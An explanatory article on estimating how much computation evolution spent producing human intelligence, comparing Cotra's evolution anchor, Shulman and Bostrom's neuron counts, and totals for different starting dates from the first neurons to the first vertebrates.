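# Which span of evolutionary history counts as the search for intelligence

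## How the cost of evolution becomes a number

The amount of computation evolution used is estimated as the number of arithmetic operations that animals' nervous systems performed while natural selection was producing human intelligence. The estimate comes from research on artificial intelligence (AI), where several writers treat evolution as an unplanned search. Variation and selection tried out an enormous number of nervous systems over hundreds of millions of years, and one lineage ended in a brain capable of mathematics. The size of that search gives a rough idea of how much computation is enough to find intelligence, but it depends on when the search began. Nervous systems are about 600 million years old, vertebrates somewhat younger and primates much younger, while the brains of human ancestors grew most of the way to their present size only within the last two or three million years.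 There is a case for starting at each of these points, and the resulting estimates differ by many factors of ten.

### The argument from evolution

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, argued that intelligence need not be as hard to build as people assumed, because natural selection had built it more than once. Octopuses and squid have large brains and good eyes, yet the last ancestor they share with vertebrates was a simple animal with a primitive net of nerves. Moravec compared the situation with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, and engineers outdid them within decades of the first success. The comparison rested mainly on power. An underpowered aircraft is very hard to design, whereas "with enough power anything will fly", and Moravec estimated that the computers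 of 1976 had about a millionth of the power of an intelligent nervous system. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, estimated that the information-handling capacity of computers had been growing about ten million times faster than that of nervous systems did during human evolution. Such growth will close any finite gap if it continues, but predicting when requires a number for the size of the gap.

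In *The Singularity*, David Chalmers (2010) reduced the reasoning to two premises. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could produce it, then people can too, within centuries. The second premise is appealing because evolution works without foresight, so people, who can plan, ought to succeed faster. Chalmers noted that an opponent might reply that evolution had supernatural help, that it relied on processes no machine can copy, that its history was too complex to duplicate, or that it needed an enormous amount of luck. The last objection is the serious one, because a wildly improbable event in our planet's past would look to us much like an ordinary one.

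Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separated two arguments that earlier writers had treated as one. The first is that evolution, a blind process, produced intelligence, which suggests that the problem is not extremely difficult and that engineers may solve it by any method. This argument needs no arithmetic, but it does need separate grounds for optimism about engineers. In the second, engineers copy evolution itself by running evolutionary algorithms, programs that vary and select candidate designs, on computers fast enough to match all the selection that natural history supplied. Whether anyone could do that depends on how much computation it would take.

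Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the best-known estimate in a 2020 forecast of when AI might transform the economy. Her "evolution anchor" is the total computation performed by all animal nervous systems since the first neurons, about 10^41 operations. The research group Epoch AI, summarizing her work, describes evolution as a very large search over neural architectures and environments that eventually stumbled on the human brain.

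*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) calls the result a "soft upper bound" on the computation needed to develop AI. It is an upper bound if human engineers search at least as efficiently as natural selection does, and there are decent reasons to think they would. Much of natural selection acts on traits other than intelligence, such as immune defenses against parasites, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom, who give these examples, could not tell whether avoiding such waste would reduce the computation by a factor of 10^5 or 10^25. The bound is soft because brain activity may not account for all the computation needed. An engineer who reran evolution would also have to simulate bodies and their surroundings, which already existed in nature.

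The number has mattered less to forecasting than one might expect. Cotra gave it a weight of 10 per cent, with the rest spread over several other estimates. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the forecast hardly changes if only a central estimate based on the human brain is kept. It is still interesting to ask how large the search was and which part of it was difficult.

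### The formula and its units

The calculation multiplies three quantities:

cost in FLOP = length of the span in seconds × number of animals alive at one time × FLOP/s per nervous system

The span runs from the chosen starting date to modern humans. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication. A shop till that totals a bill for three kinds of goods multiplies three prices by three quantities and adds the products. That takes three multiplications and two additions, or 5 FLOP. A till that did this 200 times a second would run at 1,000 FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second). In a day of 86,400 seconds, it would perform about 86 million FLOP, close to 10^8. FLOP/s is a rate and FLOP is a total, but they are easy to confuse when both are given as large powers of ten.

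An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. If one till performs roughly 10^8 FLOP a day, ten thousand of them would perform roughly 10^12, which is four orders of magnitude more.

Real faunas mix small brains with large ones, so the last two factors of the formula really stand for a sum. If T is the length of the span, N_i the average number of animals of kind i alive at one time, and f_i the FLOP/s of one such animal, then

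cost = T × (N_1 f_1 + N_2 f_2 + N_3 f_3 + …)

Usually one or two kinds of animal dominate the sum, either because they are extremely numerous or because their brains are very large. Errors also compound, so if the number of animals could be off by two orders of magnitude and the FLOP/s figure by another two, the product could be off by four. These estimates are therefore accurate to the nearest power of ten at best, and often less accurate than that.

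### Giving a brain a FLOP/s figure

Brains do not perform floating-point operations, so any FLOP/s figure for a brain has to be converted into computer terms. The most thorough attempt is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), for which he consulted more than 30 experts. Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task that a human brain can do, given the right software. He compares this to counting the bricks in an existing bridge, which shows how many are enough to build a bridge, though a cleverer builder might need fewer.

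Carlsmith gave most weight to a method that follows the signals between cells. A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, along a branching fibre to its synapses, the junctions through which it influences other neurons. A computer model has to process each spike that arrives at a synapse. In the simplest kind of model, the computer adds the strength of that synapse to a running total for the receiving neuron. This takes about one FLOP.

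Carlsmith's own summary, Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, gives the arithmetic. A human brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and a typical neuron spikes 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses each second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each arrival, to leave room for complications, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Allowing each of the brain's roughly 10^11 neurons 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for the "decision" whether to fire gives the same range.

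Carlsmith's best guess for one type of brain model is a median near 10^15 FLOP/s, with less than a 10 per cent chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21. Other methods give a wider spread of estimates. Scaling up from the retina, for instance, gives 10^12 to 10^15 if the retina mainly detects edges and motion, as Moravec held, and 10^16 to 10^20 if the estimate starts from neural networks that predict how retinal cells fire. Carlsmith treated the higher retinal figures as weak evidence, partly because those networks may use far more computation than the task requires. A central estimate of 10^15 is reasonable, but the range around it is very wide.

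A simpler rule for comparing animals is to assume one FLOP per synapse per second. This is somewhat towards the low end of the range that Carlsmith's inputs imply, which runs from 0.1 to 100 FLOP per synapse per second. The rule gives 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s for a human brain and roughly 7,500 FLOP/s for the nematode *C. elegans*, a worm with roughly 7,500 synapses. Cotra assigned a nematode 10^4 FLOP/s, but the match doesn't independently confirm the rule because Cotra's figure also relies on the synapse count. Still, the rule remains consistent across eleven orders of magnitude, which is good enough for estimates of this kind.

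This is far from settled science. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Stephen Larson 2019 2020*, Larson, who co-founded OpenWorm, a project to simulate the worm *C. elegans*, explained that no model yet captured even half of the biological behaviour of its nervous system, which has only 302 neurons. So at that time nobody had a working simulation of the worm against which to check the figure of 10^4.

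By this formula, a million nematodes living for a million years (about 3 × 10^13 seconds) perform 3 × 10^13 × 10^6 × 10^4, or 3 × 10^23 FLOP. One human brain, from birth to the age of 32 (about 10^9 seconds), performs 10^24 FLOP. The single brain performs more computation than all the worms, and only vast numbers of small animals can make up the difference.

### The candidate starting dates

The table lists the five starting points, the length of each span in seconds, and the animal alive at the start of each. Hominins are humans and their extinct relatives since the split from the line that led to chimpanzees.

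| Start | Years ago | Span in seconds | Share of the longest span | Animal at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First neurons | about 600 million | 1.9 × 10^16 | 100% | a small animal with a simple nerve net |
| First vertebrates | about 520 million | 1.6 × 10^16 | 87% | a small fish-like swimmer |
| First primates | about 65 to 75 million | 2.1 to 2.4 × 10^15 | 11 to 13% | a small tree-living mammal |
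| Split from the chimpanzee line | about 6 to 7 million | 1.9 to 2.2 × 10^14 | 1.0 to 1.2% | an ape with an ape-sized brain |
| Growth of the hominin brain | about 2 to 3 million | 6 to 9 × 10^13 | 0.3 to 0.5% | an upright-walking hominin with a brain not much larger than an ape's |

The date for the first neurons is the least certain, because nerve cells rarely leave fossils. Shulman and Bostrom put the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses at 560 million years ago or more. That animal already had a primitive nervous system, so neurons can hardly be much younger than the table's date, though they could be older. Shulman and Bostrom used a round billion years in their own calculation, deliberately longer than nervous systems have existed, and even that figure would less than double the span. Disputes over dates matter little compared with the uncertainty in the FLOP/s figures.

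The choice of start changes the time factor surprisingly little. The longest span is only 200 to 300 times the shortest, which is less than two and a half orders of magnitude. If two starts give estimates further apart than that, the rest of the gap must come from the number of animals and the size of their brains. The number of animals depends on which ones are counted. The simplest choice, the group tally, counts every member of the group the start is named after: all animals with neurons, all vertebrates, all primates or all hominins. A later start then shortens the span and also excludes most of the animals.

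### What a later start leaves out

Suppose the count begins at the split from the chimpanzee line. The result is the cost of getting from an ape to a human. It includes nothing for the ape, which arrives with eyes, hands, a memory and a large brain that learns. As long as one counts the same animals throughout, the two costs add up in the obvious way:

cost from nerve net to human = cost from nerve net to ape + cost from ape to human

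Starting the count later always gives a smaller number because it drops the first term, no matter how much of the difficulty lay in the dropped stretch. A low figure from a late start is therefore not evidence that intelligence is easy to find from nothing. It gives a bound on the effort needed to build AI only if engineers already have something equivalent to the starting animal, or can get it easily.

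Even the earliest start in the table needs a premise of this sort. Shulman and Bostrom see a case for leaving out everything before nervous systems. Computers run on electricity, so nobody has to reinvent the molecules cells use to handle energy, even though molecular evolution may have used up a large part of all selection so far. This argument is convincing for metabolism but less so for everything else that came before neurons. Shulman and Bostrom themselves cite the computer scientist Eric Baum, who argued that the organisation of the genome, which is far older than any brain, already gave evolution a valuable way of representing designs. The later starts assume much more. A count from the first primates is useful to an engineer who already has the equivalent of a small mammal that can see, climb and learn from experience. For an engineer who has only a nerve net, it covers only the later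 part of the search.

The premise is riskiest where evolution may have been lucky. A hard step is an evolutionary change whose expected waiting time, once everything it depends on is in place, is longer than the time a planet stays habitable. Such a step never happens on most planets, so if intelligence requires one, observers exist only on the few where it did. The count leaves out any hard step before the starting date, along with the animal it produced. For a hard step within the span, the count covers only the one planet where the step happened to succeed. Shulman and Bostrom point out that repeating that success reliably might require simulating evolution on vast numbers of planets, which would take many orders of magnitude more computation.

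## Counting from the first neurons

Of the five starting dates, the first neurons give the longest span and include the most animals, so they give the largest total. In the two best-known calculations, Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* ("TAI" is transformative AI), multiplied time by the number of worms, while Shulman and Bostrom multiplied time by the number of neurons, using a count that starts from insects.

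### Cotra's evolution anchor

Cotra needed to know how long nervous systems have existed and how much computation they all do together per second. Almost all animals have neurons, so she took neurons to be about as old as the split between animals and other complex-celled life. The TimeTree website dates that split to about 6 × 10^8 years ago. Biologists dispute whether neurons evolved once or twice, but the answer hardly affects a date this rough. The span is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounded to 10^16.

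For the second number she started from a blog post that tallies wild animals. It implied that between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes are alive at any one time. She took 10^21 of them at 10^4 FLOP/s each:

10^21 nematodes × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^25 FLOP/s

10^16 seconds × 10^25 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

Without the rounding of the span the answer would be 1.9 × 10^41, a difference too small to matter here.

The estimate uses nematodes to represent all animals because of a comparison with humans. Seven billion humans at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, nearly as much as all the nematodes, but the human population has only recently been that large. Shulman and Bostrom put it below 10^7 before agriculture, which would make the combined rate at most 10^22 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the nematodes' rate. Seven billion people living for a century would perform about 2 × 10^34 FLOP, or one five-millionth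 of the anchor. Cotra thought the population of tiny animals had probably stayed about the same throughout, so she used the nematode as the average animal for the whole span. She called it the average "ancestor", which is misleading because the sum covers all animals, and nearly all of them belong to lineages that did not lead to humans.

She had spent the least time on this estimate and was sceptical that it was the right comparison for AI. In her forecast she multiplied it by an uncertain factor with a median of one, a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude and a longer tail on the low side.

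Cotra saw reasons why her estimate might be too high. The size of an animal population depends on how many animals a habitat can feed, not on how many an efficient search would need. Whether an animal leaves offspring is also partly luck, so natural selection works from a noisy signal, and an engineer could set tests that depend less on chance. The estimate might also be too low, because it leaves out whatever came before true neurons, and because simulating the DNA of an animal with very few neurons might take more computation than simulating its nerves. Cotra made no correction in either direction and admitted that this was an "easy fudge".

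She gave the anchor a 10 per cent weight, which was her probability that training a transformative model with 2020 methods would take about this much computation. She gave another 10 per cent to the possibility that it would take more, and could see someone defending 25 per cent for that, but not 50. The remaining 80 per cent went to lower estimates.

Her main reason for expecting that less computation would be enough was AlphaStar, a program DeepMind trained to play the strategy game StarCraft II using about 10^23 FLOP. At 10^25 FLOP/s, the world's nervous systems perform that much computation in a hundredth of a second. If machine learning needed as much computation as evolution did to reach a given level of ability, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and jellyfish-like. The same argument applies to later systems. *Contra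 Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* quotes an estimate of 5 × 10^25 FLOP for training GPT-5, OpenAI's main language model of 2025, which is equivalent to five seconds of computation by the world's nervous systems.

This is strong evidence that some abilities can be found with far less computation than evolution used, but not that all of them can. In 2020 Cotra thought that models had not yet clearly shown they could learn new skills quickly, and that finding abilities of this kind might take as much computation as evolution used.

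### Checking the animals

The nematode figure has held up well. Van den Hoogen, Geisen and Crowther summarise their 2019 census in *Global soil nematode abundance under current and future climate scenarios*. The census put 4.4 × 10^20 nematodes in the world's surface soils. At 10^4 FLOP/s each, these worms perform 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP/s, a little under half of Cotra's rate. The census did not cover nematodes in deeper soil or underwater sediment, so 10^21 is a reasonable total.

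Arthropods are the other animals numerous enough to matter. Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, used thousands of measurements from around 500 sites to estimate that there are about 10^19 soil arthropods, to within a factor of two. About 95 per cent are mites and springtails. Soil arthropods would have to average 10^6 FLOP/s each to match the nematodes' total computation.

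It is hard to say how much computation soil arthropods would add. Suppose a mite has 3,000 neurons, in line with the few thousand that Shulman and Bostrom allow most small insects. The worm *C. elegans* has about 25 synapses per neuron, and humans have at least 1,000. At one FLOP per synapse per second, a mite would then perform between 7.5 × 10^4 and 3 × 10^6 FLOP/s. All soil arthropods together would add from less than a tenth to three times the nematodes' total. Cotra may therefore have left out a group as important as the nematodes she counted, but including it would raise her total by less than one order of magnitude.

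She also projected present numbers back over the whole span. *The Use of Plant Growth-Promoting Bacteria to Prevent Nematode Damage to Plants* gives nematodes an age of 500 million to a billion years, so they probably existed for most of that time. Their past numbers are less certain. According to Van den Hoogen and colleagues, 38 per cent of today's soil nematodes live in sub-Arctic regions. There was also no soil like today's before plants spread over the land. Still, a much smaller population early on would not change the total very much. If the population had been only a tenth of its present size for the first quarter of the span, the total would fall by less than a quarter.

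Ahuja and Schmidt estimated the same quantity from energy rather than from animals. Their upper bounds, 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 FLOP, are slightly below Cotra's figure.

### Shulman and Bostrom's neuron count

Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons rather than animals because they approached the problem as if planning to run the search on a computer. Scoring the candidates is usually the part of an evolutionary algorithm that takes the most computation. To score a candidate brain, the computer would probably have to simulate its development, learning and thinking.

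The estimate starts with 10^19 insects. A honeybee has just under a million neurons, an ant about 250,000, a fruit fly 100,000 and most smaller insects perhaps a few thousand. If every insect had as many neurons as a fruit fly, there would be 10^24 insect neurons in total. Multiplying by ten to account for all other animals, including birds, reptiles, mammals and the small crustaceans called copepods, gives 10^25.

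Shulman and Bostrom meant their insect figure to be high, and the newer census by Rosenberg and colleagues suggests that it is. About 95 per cent of the 10^19 animals the census found in the soil are mites and springtails, which are very small and are not insects. At 3,000 neurons each, they have about 3 × 10^22 neurons in total. If the other 5 per cent have as many neurons as ants, they add about 10^23. Together, that is roughly a seventh of Shulman and Bostrom's figure for insects. Arthropods living above ground would raise the total, but Rosenberg and colleagues are much less sure how many of those there are.

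The next factor is the computation needed to simulate one neuron, which varies far more than the number of neurons does. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces the electrical behaviour of a neuron's membrane, takes 1.2 million FLOP/s. More detailed models divide each neuron into many compartments and need three or four orders of magnitude more. A model that represents whole groups of neurons at once could need two or three orders of magnitude less than the very simple one.

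Shulman and Bostrom then asked how fast a computer would have to be to get through a billion years of this in one year. It would have to run a billion times faster than nature:

required speed = 10^25 neurons × 10^9 × FLOP/s per neuron

Their published estimate is a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. This is a rate, so comparing it with Cotra's total requires multiplying it by the length of the run, which is about 3 × 10^7 seconds for one year. The table shows the result, calculated from their stated inputs.

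| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed for a one-year run (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple neuron | 10^3 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 × 10^6 | 1.2 × 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Many compartments | 1.2 × 10^9 to 1.2 × 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

The top of the range matches the printed 10^44, but the bottom doesn't match the printed 10^31. The least demanding model mentioned needs 1 FLOP/s per neuron, which gives 10^34. Getting 10^31 would require a model that needs only a thousandth of a FLOP/s per neuron. Perhaps the three orders of magnitude for the least demanding model were subtracted twice.

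Another remark in the same passage also fits 10^34 better. Shulman and Bostrom wrote that another century of hardware progress would not close the gap. The fastest computer at the time ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and they assumed a gain of one order of magnitude every 6.7 years, or about fifteen orders of magnitude in a century. That reaches 10^31, which is almost exactly the printed low end but a thousand times less than 10^34.

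The correction changes how the two estimates compare. The printed low end converts to 3 × 10^38 FLOP, which would put Cotra's 10^41 well inside Shulman and Bostrom's range. The corrected low end is 3 × 10^41, so her figure falls just below the range.

Part of the reason is that Cotra's estimate assigns each worm little computation. A nematode with 302 neurons and 10^4 FLOP/s uses about 33 FLOP/s per neuron, well below the 1,000 of the very simple model. At 33 FLOP/s per neuron, Shulman and Bostrom's animals would perform 10^43 FLOP, a hundred times Cotra's total. About a factor of 30 comes from their larger number of neurons and a factor of 3 from the longer span. The remaining gap up to 10^51 comes from a disagreement about how much detail in a neuron matters, which counting animals can't settle.

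### What an engineer gets free

Counting from the first neurons leaves out about 85 per cent of the roughly four billion years since life began, and an even larger share of the organisms. Shulman and Bostrom cite estimates of 4 to 6 × 10^30 bacteria and similar cells alive today, compared with their figure of 10^19 insects. The justification for starting there is that the ideas worth copying lie in the structure of nervous systems. Shulman and Bostrom report that the AI researcher Shane Legg gave this reason in 2008 for expecting people to repeat evolution's progress in much less time and with far less computation. Legg accepted that the full resources of evolution were far out of reach.

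If the count starts at the first neurons, everything that evolved after the first nerve net has to be searched for again. Cotra described the starting point as a "randomly-connected nerve net with dozens of cells", and assumed that human ingenuity had done very little to shorten the search from there to a brain that learns well. Taken literally, this includes the search for abilities that engineers can already build. Programs could recognise objects and control movement in 2020, and had learned to do so with a tiny fraction of the computation that went into evolving eyes and limbs. Cotra gave this as one reason the anchor was probably too high.

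The computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings depends on how realistic they have to be. Physical accuracy down to the smallest scale would take an infeasible amount, but Shulman and Bostrom thought it was unlikely to be necessary. They thought an artificial world designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably do better than a copy of nature. Natural selection often works against intelligence, because a bigger brain uses energy and takes longer to mature, and an animal that will probably die young has little time to benefit from what it learns. They also expected that a good test could measure an animal's competence without simulating its whole life. If so, even the estimate for simulating the neurons alone is too high.

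### The case for starting earlier

The strongest argument for an earlier start concerns the genome. Shulman and Bostrom report a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived. That is a small number compared with what there was to search. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, or 6 × 10^9 bits, so the number of possible sequences of that length is

2^(6 × 10^9) ≈ 10^(1.8 × 10^9)

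a one followed by 1.8 billion zeros. Trying 10^40 of them at random would achieve nothing. Baum concluded that evolution could not have relied on brute force, and that the way the genome is organised was itself a valuable discovery. In a review of Baum's book, Palermo (2020) describes the genome as a compression of the results of an enormous computation, and traces the generality of the human mind to how compact the program is. On this view the first animal with a nerve net already had a very good way of describing nervous systems, and an engineer who starts with only the nerve net is worse off than the animal was.

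Cotra's report gives some idea of how much computation such a description might save. Another of her estimates, the "genome anchor", assumes that researchers could build a model with only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes. Her median for training it was 3 × 10^33 FLOP, compared with 10^38 for an ordinary neural network trained on similarly slow feedback. The compact description therefore saves about four and a half orders of magnitude. But Cotra doubted that researchers could quickly design one, because they would have to work out how the genome builds a brain or invent something equally good without that knowledge. If she was right, a count from the first neurons leaves out work by evolution that researchers could not quickly replace.

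One reply is that engineers do this part by hand. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* compares the human genome to the code that a programmer writes for a learning system, and a person's lifetime of learning to the training of that system. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a human's.) Nothing in this comparison corresponds to evolution, because the programmers do the work that evolution did. This is a good argument against the view that the search has to be rerun. It is less helpful for estimating how large the original search was, since that doesn't depend on whether human thought can replace it.

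A different argument for an earlier start is that cells compute without neurons. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single large cell with many nuclei, and it can find efficient routes between scattered pieces of food and react again to stimuli it has met before. Bajpai, Lucas-DeMott and colleagues (2025), in *Morphological computational capacity of Physarum polycephalum*, photographed more than 500 samples every half hour for one to three days. They used the area the mould explored and the chemical energy available to it to calculate that it can perform at most about 10^33 logical operations in 24 hours, or 10^28 a second. This limit is a thousand times Cotra's rate for all the nervous systems on Earth.

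This result is a reason to be suspicious of the unit. The calculation uses the Margolus–Levitin theorem, which limits how fast a physical system can pass from one fully distinguishable state to another. In the version that Bajpai and colleagues use, the maximum number of operations a second is E/πħ, where E is the accessible energy and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10^-34 joule-seconds. One joule therefore allows up to 3 × 10^33 operations a second, whether it is in a slime mould or a cup of tea. The mould's actual rate of computing could be lower than this limit by a huge factor.

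Kurian (2025), in *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe*, extended this kind of reasoning to all organisms with complex cells. Their total mass implies about 5 × 10^26 cells. Kurian assumed 100 protein fibres per cell and 10^13 operations a second per fibre, and arrived at roughly 10^41 operations a second in total. These inputs give 10^58 to 10^59 operations over the age of the Earth, about 1.4 × 10^17 seconds, although Kurian's printed upper bound is 10^60.

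The high speed per fibre comes from superradiance, in which many molecules share a single particle of light and give it off faster than any one could alone. Kurian's group has measured signs of it in such fibres at room temperature, but the measurements don't show that cells use it to compute anything. Without evidence that they do, there is no reason to include it in the computation it took to find intelligence.

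Kurian also estimates about 10^25 operations a second for neurons alone, the same as Cotra's rate, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Kurian started from the mass of all animals, took 1 per cent of it to be brain and divided by the mass of a neuron, which gives about 2 × 10^22 neurons. Cotra counts 3 × 10^23 in nematodes alone. The two rates match only because Kurian allowed each neuron 1,000 operations a second, about thirty times Cotra's figure for a nematode neuron.

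Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell (2015), in *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere*, estimated that the DNA in living things contains 5.3 × 10^37 base pairs, the letters of the genetic code. If cells were reading all of it at 30 letters a second, they would perform about 10^39 "nucleotide operations" a second. Nobody knows what share of it cells are reading at any one time. Actively growing *E. coli* bacteria read about a quarter of their genes, and the share in the wild is probably much lower.

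Animals hold under 1 per cent of this DNA, and cells read DNA mostly to keep themselves running, which is work that an engineer with an electricity supply can skip. The same objection applies to an estimate of 10^35 bits a second that *Life's Energy and Information* attributes to Gorshkov, who assumed that all life processes information as efficiently as physics allows.

The genome is a good reason to think that counting from the first neurons misses something valuable, but the molecular figures mostly measure other things. We still lack a number for the part of earlier evolution that made later brains easier to find. Cotra named the precursors of neurons as one candidate but did not count them.

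### The anchors report in 2026

Opinion on Cotra's report is divided. Astral Codex Ten judged in February 2026 that most of its method had held up, since AI did improve mainly through larger amounts of computation, but that its central date, in the 2050s, was far too late. The main mistake was that Cotra expected better algorithms to make each unit of computation about 30 per cent more effective every year, when the true figure was nearer 200 per cent. With corrected growth rates, a later version of the model gives a date of 2030. (The retrospective gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, which is four orders of magnitude too high.) *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* is much harsher. It argues that what individual nematodes compute has no bearing on how humans evolved, and that a method that allows such a number deserves no trust elsewhere. The nematodes had almost no effect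 on the mistaken date, but the complaint about them is fair if the anchor is supposed to measure the path that led to humans. It is weaker if the anchor is a loose upper bound, which is closer to how Holden Karnofsky defended the method in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, while agreeing with most of the specific criticisms.

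## Counting from the first vertebrates or the first primates

A count that starts with the first vertebrates, about 520 million years ago, excludes every worm, mite and insect and keeps mainly the fish. A count that starts with the first primates, about 70 million years ago, excludes the fish as well. No total in FLOP appears to have been published for either start, so the totals below are new calculations from published figures for animals and cells. Critics of Cotra's anchor have mostly addressed things other than its starting date. None of the nine criticisms that Ahuja and Schmidt list would change that date, though one would raise the anchor to 10^60 FLOP by simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule.

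Both calculations use one FLOP per synapse per second. That gives 1,000 FLOP/s for a neuron with 1,000 synapses, the same as the very simple neuron model that Shulman and Bostrom considered.

### Counting the fish

Fish probably outnumber all other vertebrates combined. Reducing Suffering's *How many wild animals are there* gives 10^13 to 10^15 fish or more, compared with 10^11 to 10^12 mammals and up to 4 × 10^11 birds. Reptiles and amphibians could number as many as 10^14 each, but those upper figures are extrapolated from a few plots of rainforest, including one in Puerto Rico with 3.5 reptiles per square metre.

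The zebrafish, a laboratory fish about 4 cm long, has about 5 × 10^6 neurons, and is one of the very few fish whose neurons anyone has counted. If it is typical, the arithmetic for 10^15 fish is

10^15 fish × 5 × 10^6 neurons × 10^3 FLOP/s = 5 × 10^24 FLOP/s

1.6 × 10^16 seconds × 5 × 10^24 FLOP/s = 8 × 10^40 FLOP

With only 10^13 fish, the total would be 8 × 10^38.

The larger number is more likely. Most fish are small, hard to catch and live in the mesopelagic zone, between 200 and 1,000 metres down. Milo Lab, a research group at the Weizmann Institute of Science, combined two estimates of their total mass. The estimate from trawl catches is about 10^9 tonnes, but nets miss many fish. The other estimate comes from sonar. Researchers send out sound from a ship, measure the echo and divide it by the echo that a kilogram of fish returns. But a gas-filled swim bladder reflects sound far better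 than flesh does, and nobody knows what share of these fish have one. Varying that share changes the sonar estimate almost ninefold. Milo Lab took the geometric mean of the two estimates (the square root of their product) and treated it as uncertain by about a factor of ten. Dividing that mean by the weight of a typical lanternfish gives roughly 10^15 fish.

Scaling up directly from a net haul is even less reliable. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Bristlemouth dominance* (2019) describes a haul of about 4,000 fish, of which 40 to 50 per cent were bristlemouths, tiny glowing fish that are probably the most numerous vertebrates on Earth. The haul implied 1 to 12 bristlemouths per cubic metre of water. The mesopelagic zone makes up a fifth of the ocean, so even one per cubic metre would mean about 2.6 × 10^17 bristlemouths. At a third of a gram each, they would weigh eight times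 as much as the highest sonar estimate for all the fish in the sea. The net probably passed through an unusually crowded patch.

Eukaryote Writes Blog's *How many neurons are there?* avoids the problem of estimating the number of fish by starting from their total weight. It takes the high sonar figure of 10^10 tonnes and divides it in two extreme ways. In the first, fish the size of bristlemouths make up almost all the weight. In the second, the fish have the same mix of sizes as those people catch. For this second case, the blog estimates brain size from body size and assumes that every fish brain has as many neurons per gram as a zebrafish's. The table converts these figures, and the simpler ones above, into totals since the first vertebrates.

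| Fish alive at one time | Neurons in all fish | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13, all like zebrafish | 5 × 10^19 | 8 × 10^38 |
| 10^15, all like zebrafish | 5 × 10^21 | 8 × 10^40 |
| about 2 × 10^14, sizes as in human catches | 4.2 × 10^22 | 7 × 10^41 |
| about 2.8 × 10^16, nearly all like bristlemouths | 1.45 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^42 |

The two bottom rows differ more than a hundredfold in the number of fish but only three- or fourfold in the number of neurons, because bigger fish have bigger brains. The estimates therefore depend mainly on the total weight of fish. If that weight is nearer to the estimate from net catches, both rows fall by a factor of ten, to about 10^41.

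The blog also gives the only published tally for vertebrates. Its total is 1.5 × 10^31 to 5.25 × 10^31 neuron-years (one neuron-year is one neuron alive for one year), or 5 × 10^41 to 1.7 × 10^42 FLOP at 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron. Land vertebrates make almost no difference, since together, including humans, they have at most 3.5 × 10^21 neurons today. The blog counts from 360 million years ago, when predatory fish diversified, reasoning that many kinds of predator need plenty of prey. This is a sensible guess, but there are no data on fish numbers from nearly that long ago. Starting at 520 million years ago instead raises the total by less than half.

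Counting from the first vertebrates therefore gives a best estimate of about 10^41 FLOP, with a range from 10^39 to 10^42. Much of the uncertainty comes from the number of synapses per neuron. If fish neurons had only 25 synapses each, like those of *C. elegans*, every total in the table would be 40 times lower.

That central figure equals Cotra's total for all animals, because hers is effectively a count of nematodes. In the calculation above, fish perform about 5 × 10^24 FLOP/s, half as much as her nematodes. If the sonar figure is right, fish may perform several times more than the nematodes. Her total should include fish, and should probably be a few times higher. Starting with vertebrates removes much less computation than this correction adds, so anyone using the evolution anchor as an upper bound can ignore the choice between these two starting points.

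### What the vertebrate brain supplies

The choice of starting point matters much more for what the engineer must already have. An early vertebrate had a spinal cord and, at the front of its body, a brain divided into forebrain, midbrain and hindbrain. It could bring information from several senses together in one place and turn it into a single course of action. A nerve net, in which signals spread through a loose mesh of cells, has no comparable structure.

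The common ancestor of living vertebrates could probably also learn from reward. The best evidence comes from lampreys, jawless fish whose line split from ours roughly 500 million years ago. Their basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the forebrain, are connected in much the same way as ours. In mammals, the basal ganglia help to choose between competing actions. Cells that release dopamine signal to them whether an outcome was better or worse than expected, and the animal becomes more likely to repeat whatever went well. Lampreys and mammals are unlikely to have evolved such similar wiring separately, so their common ancestor probably had it.

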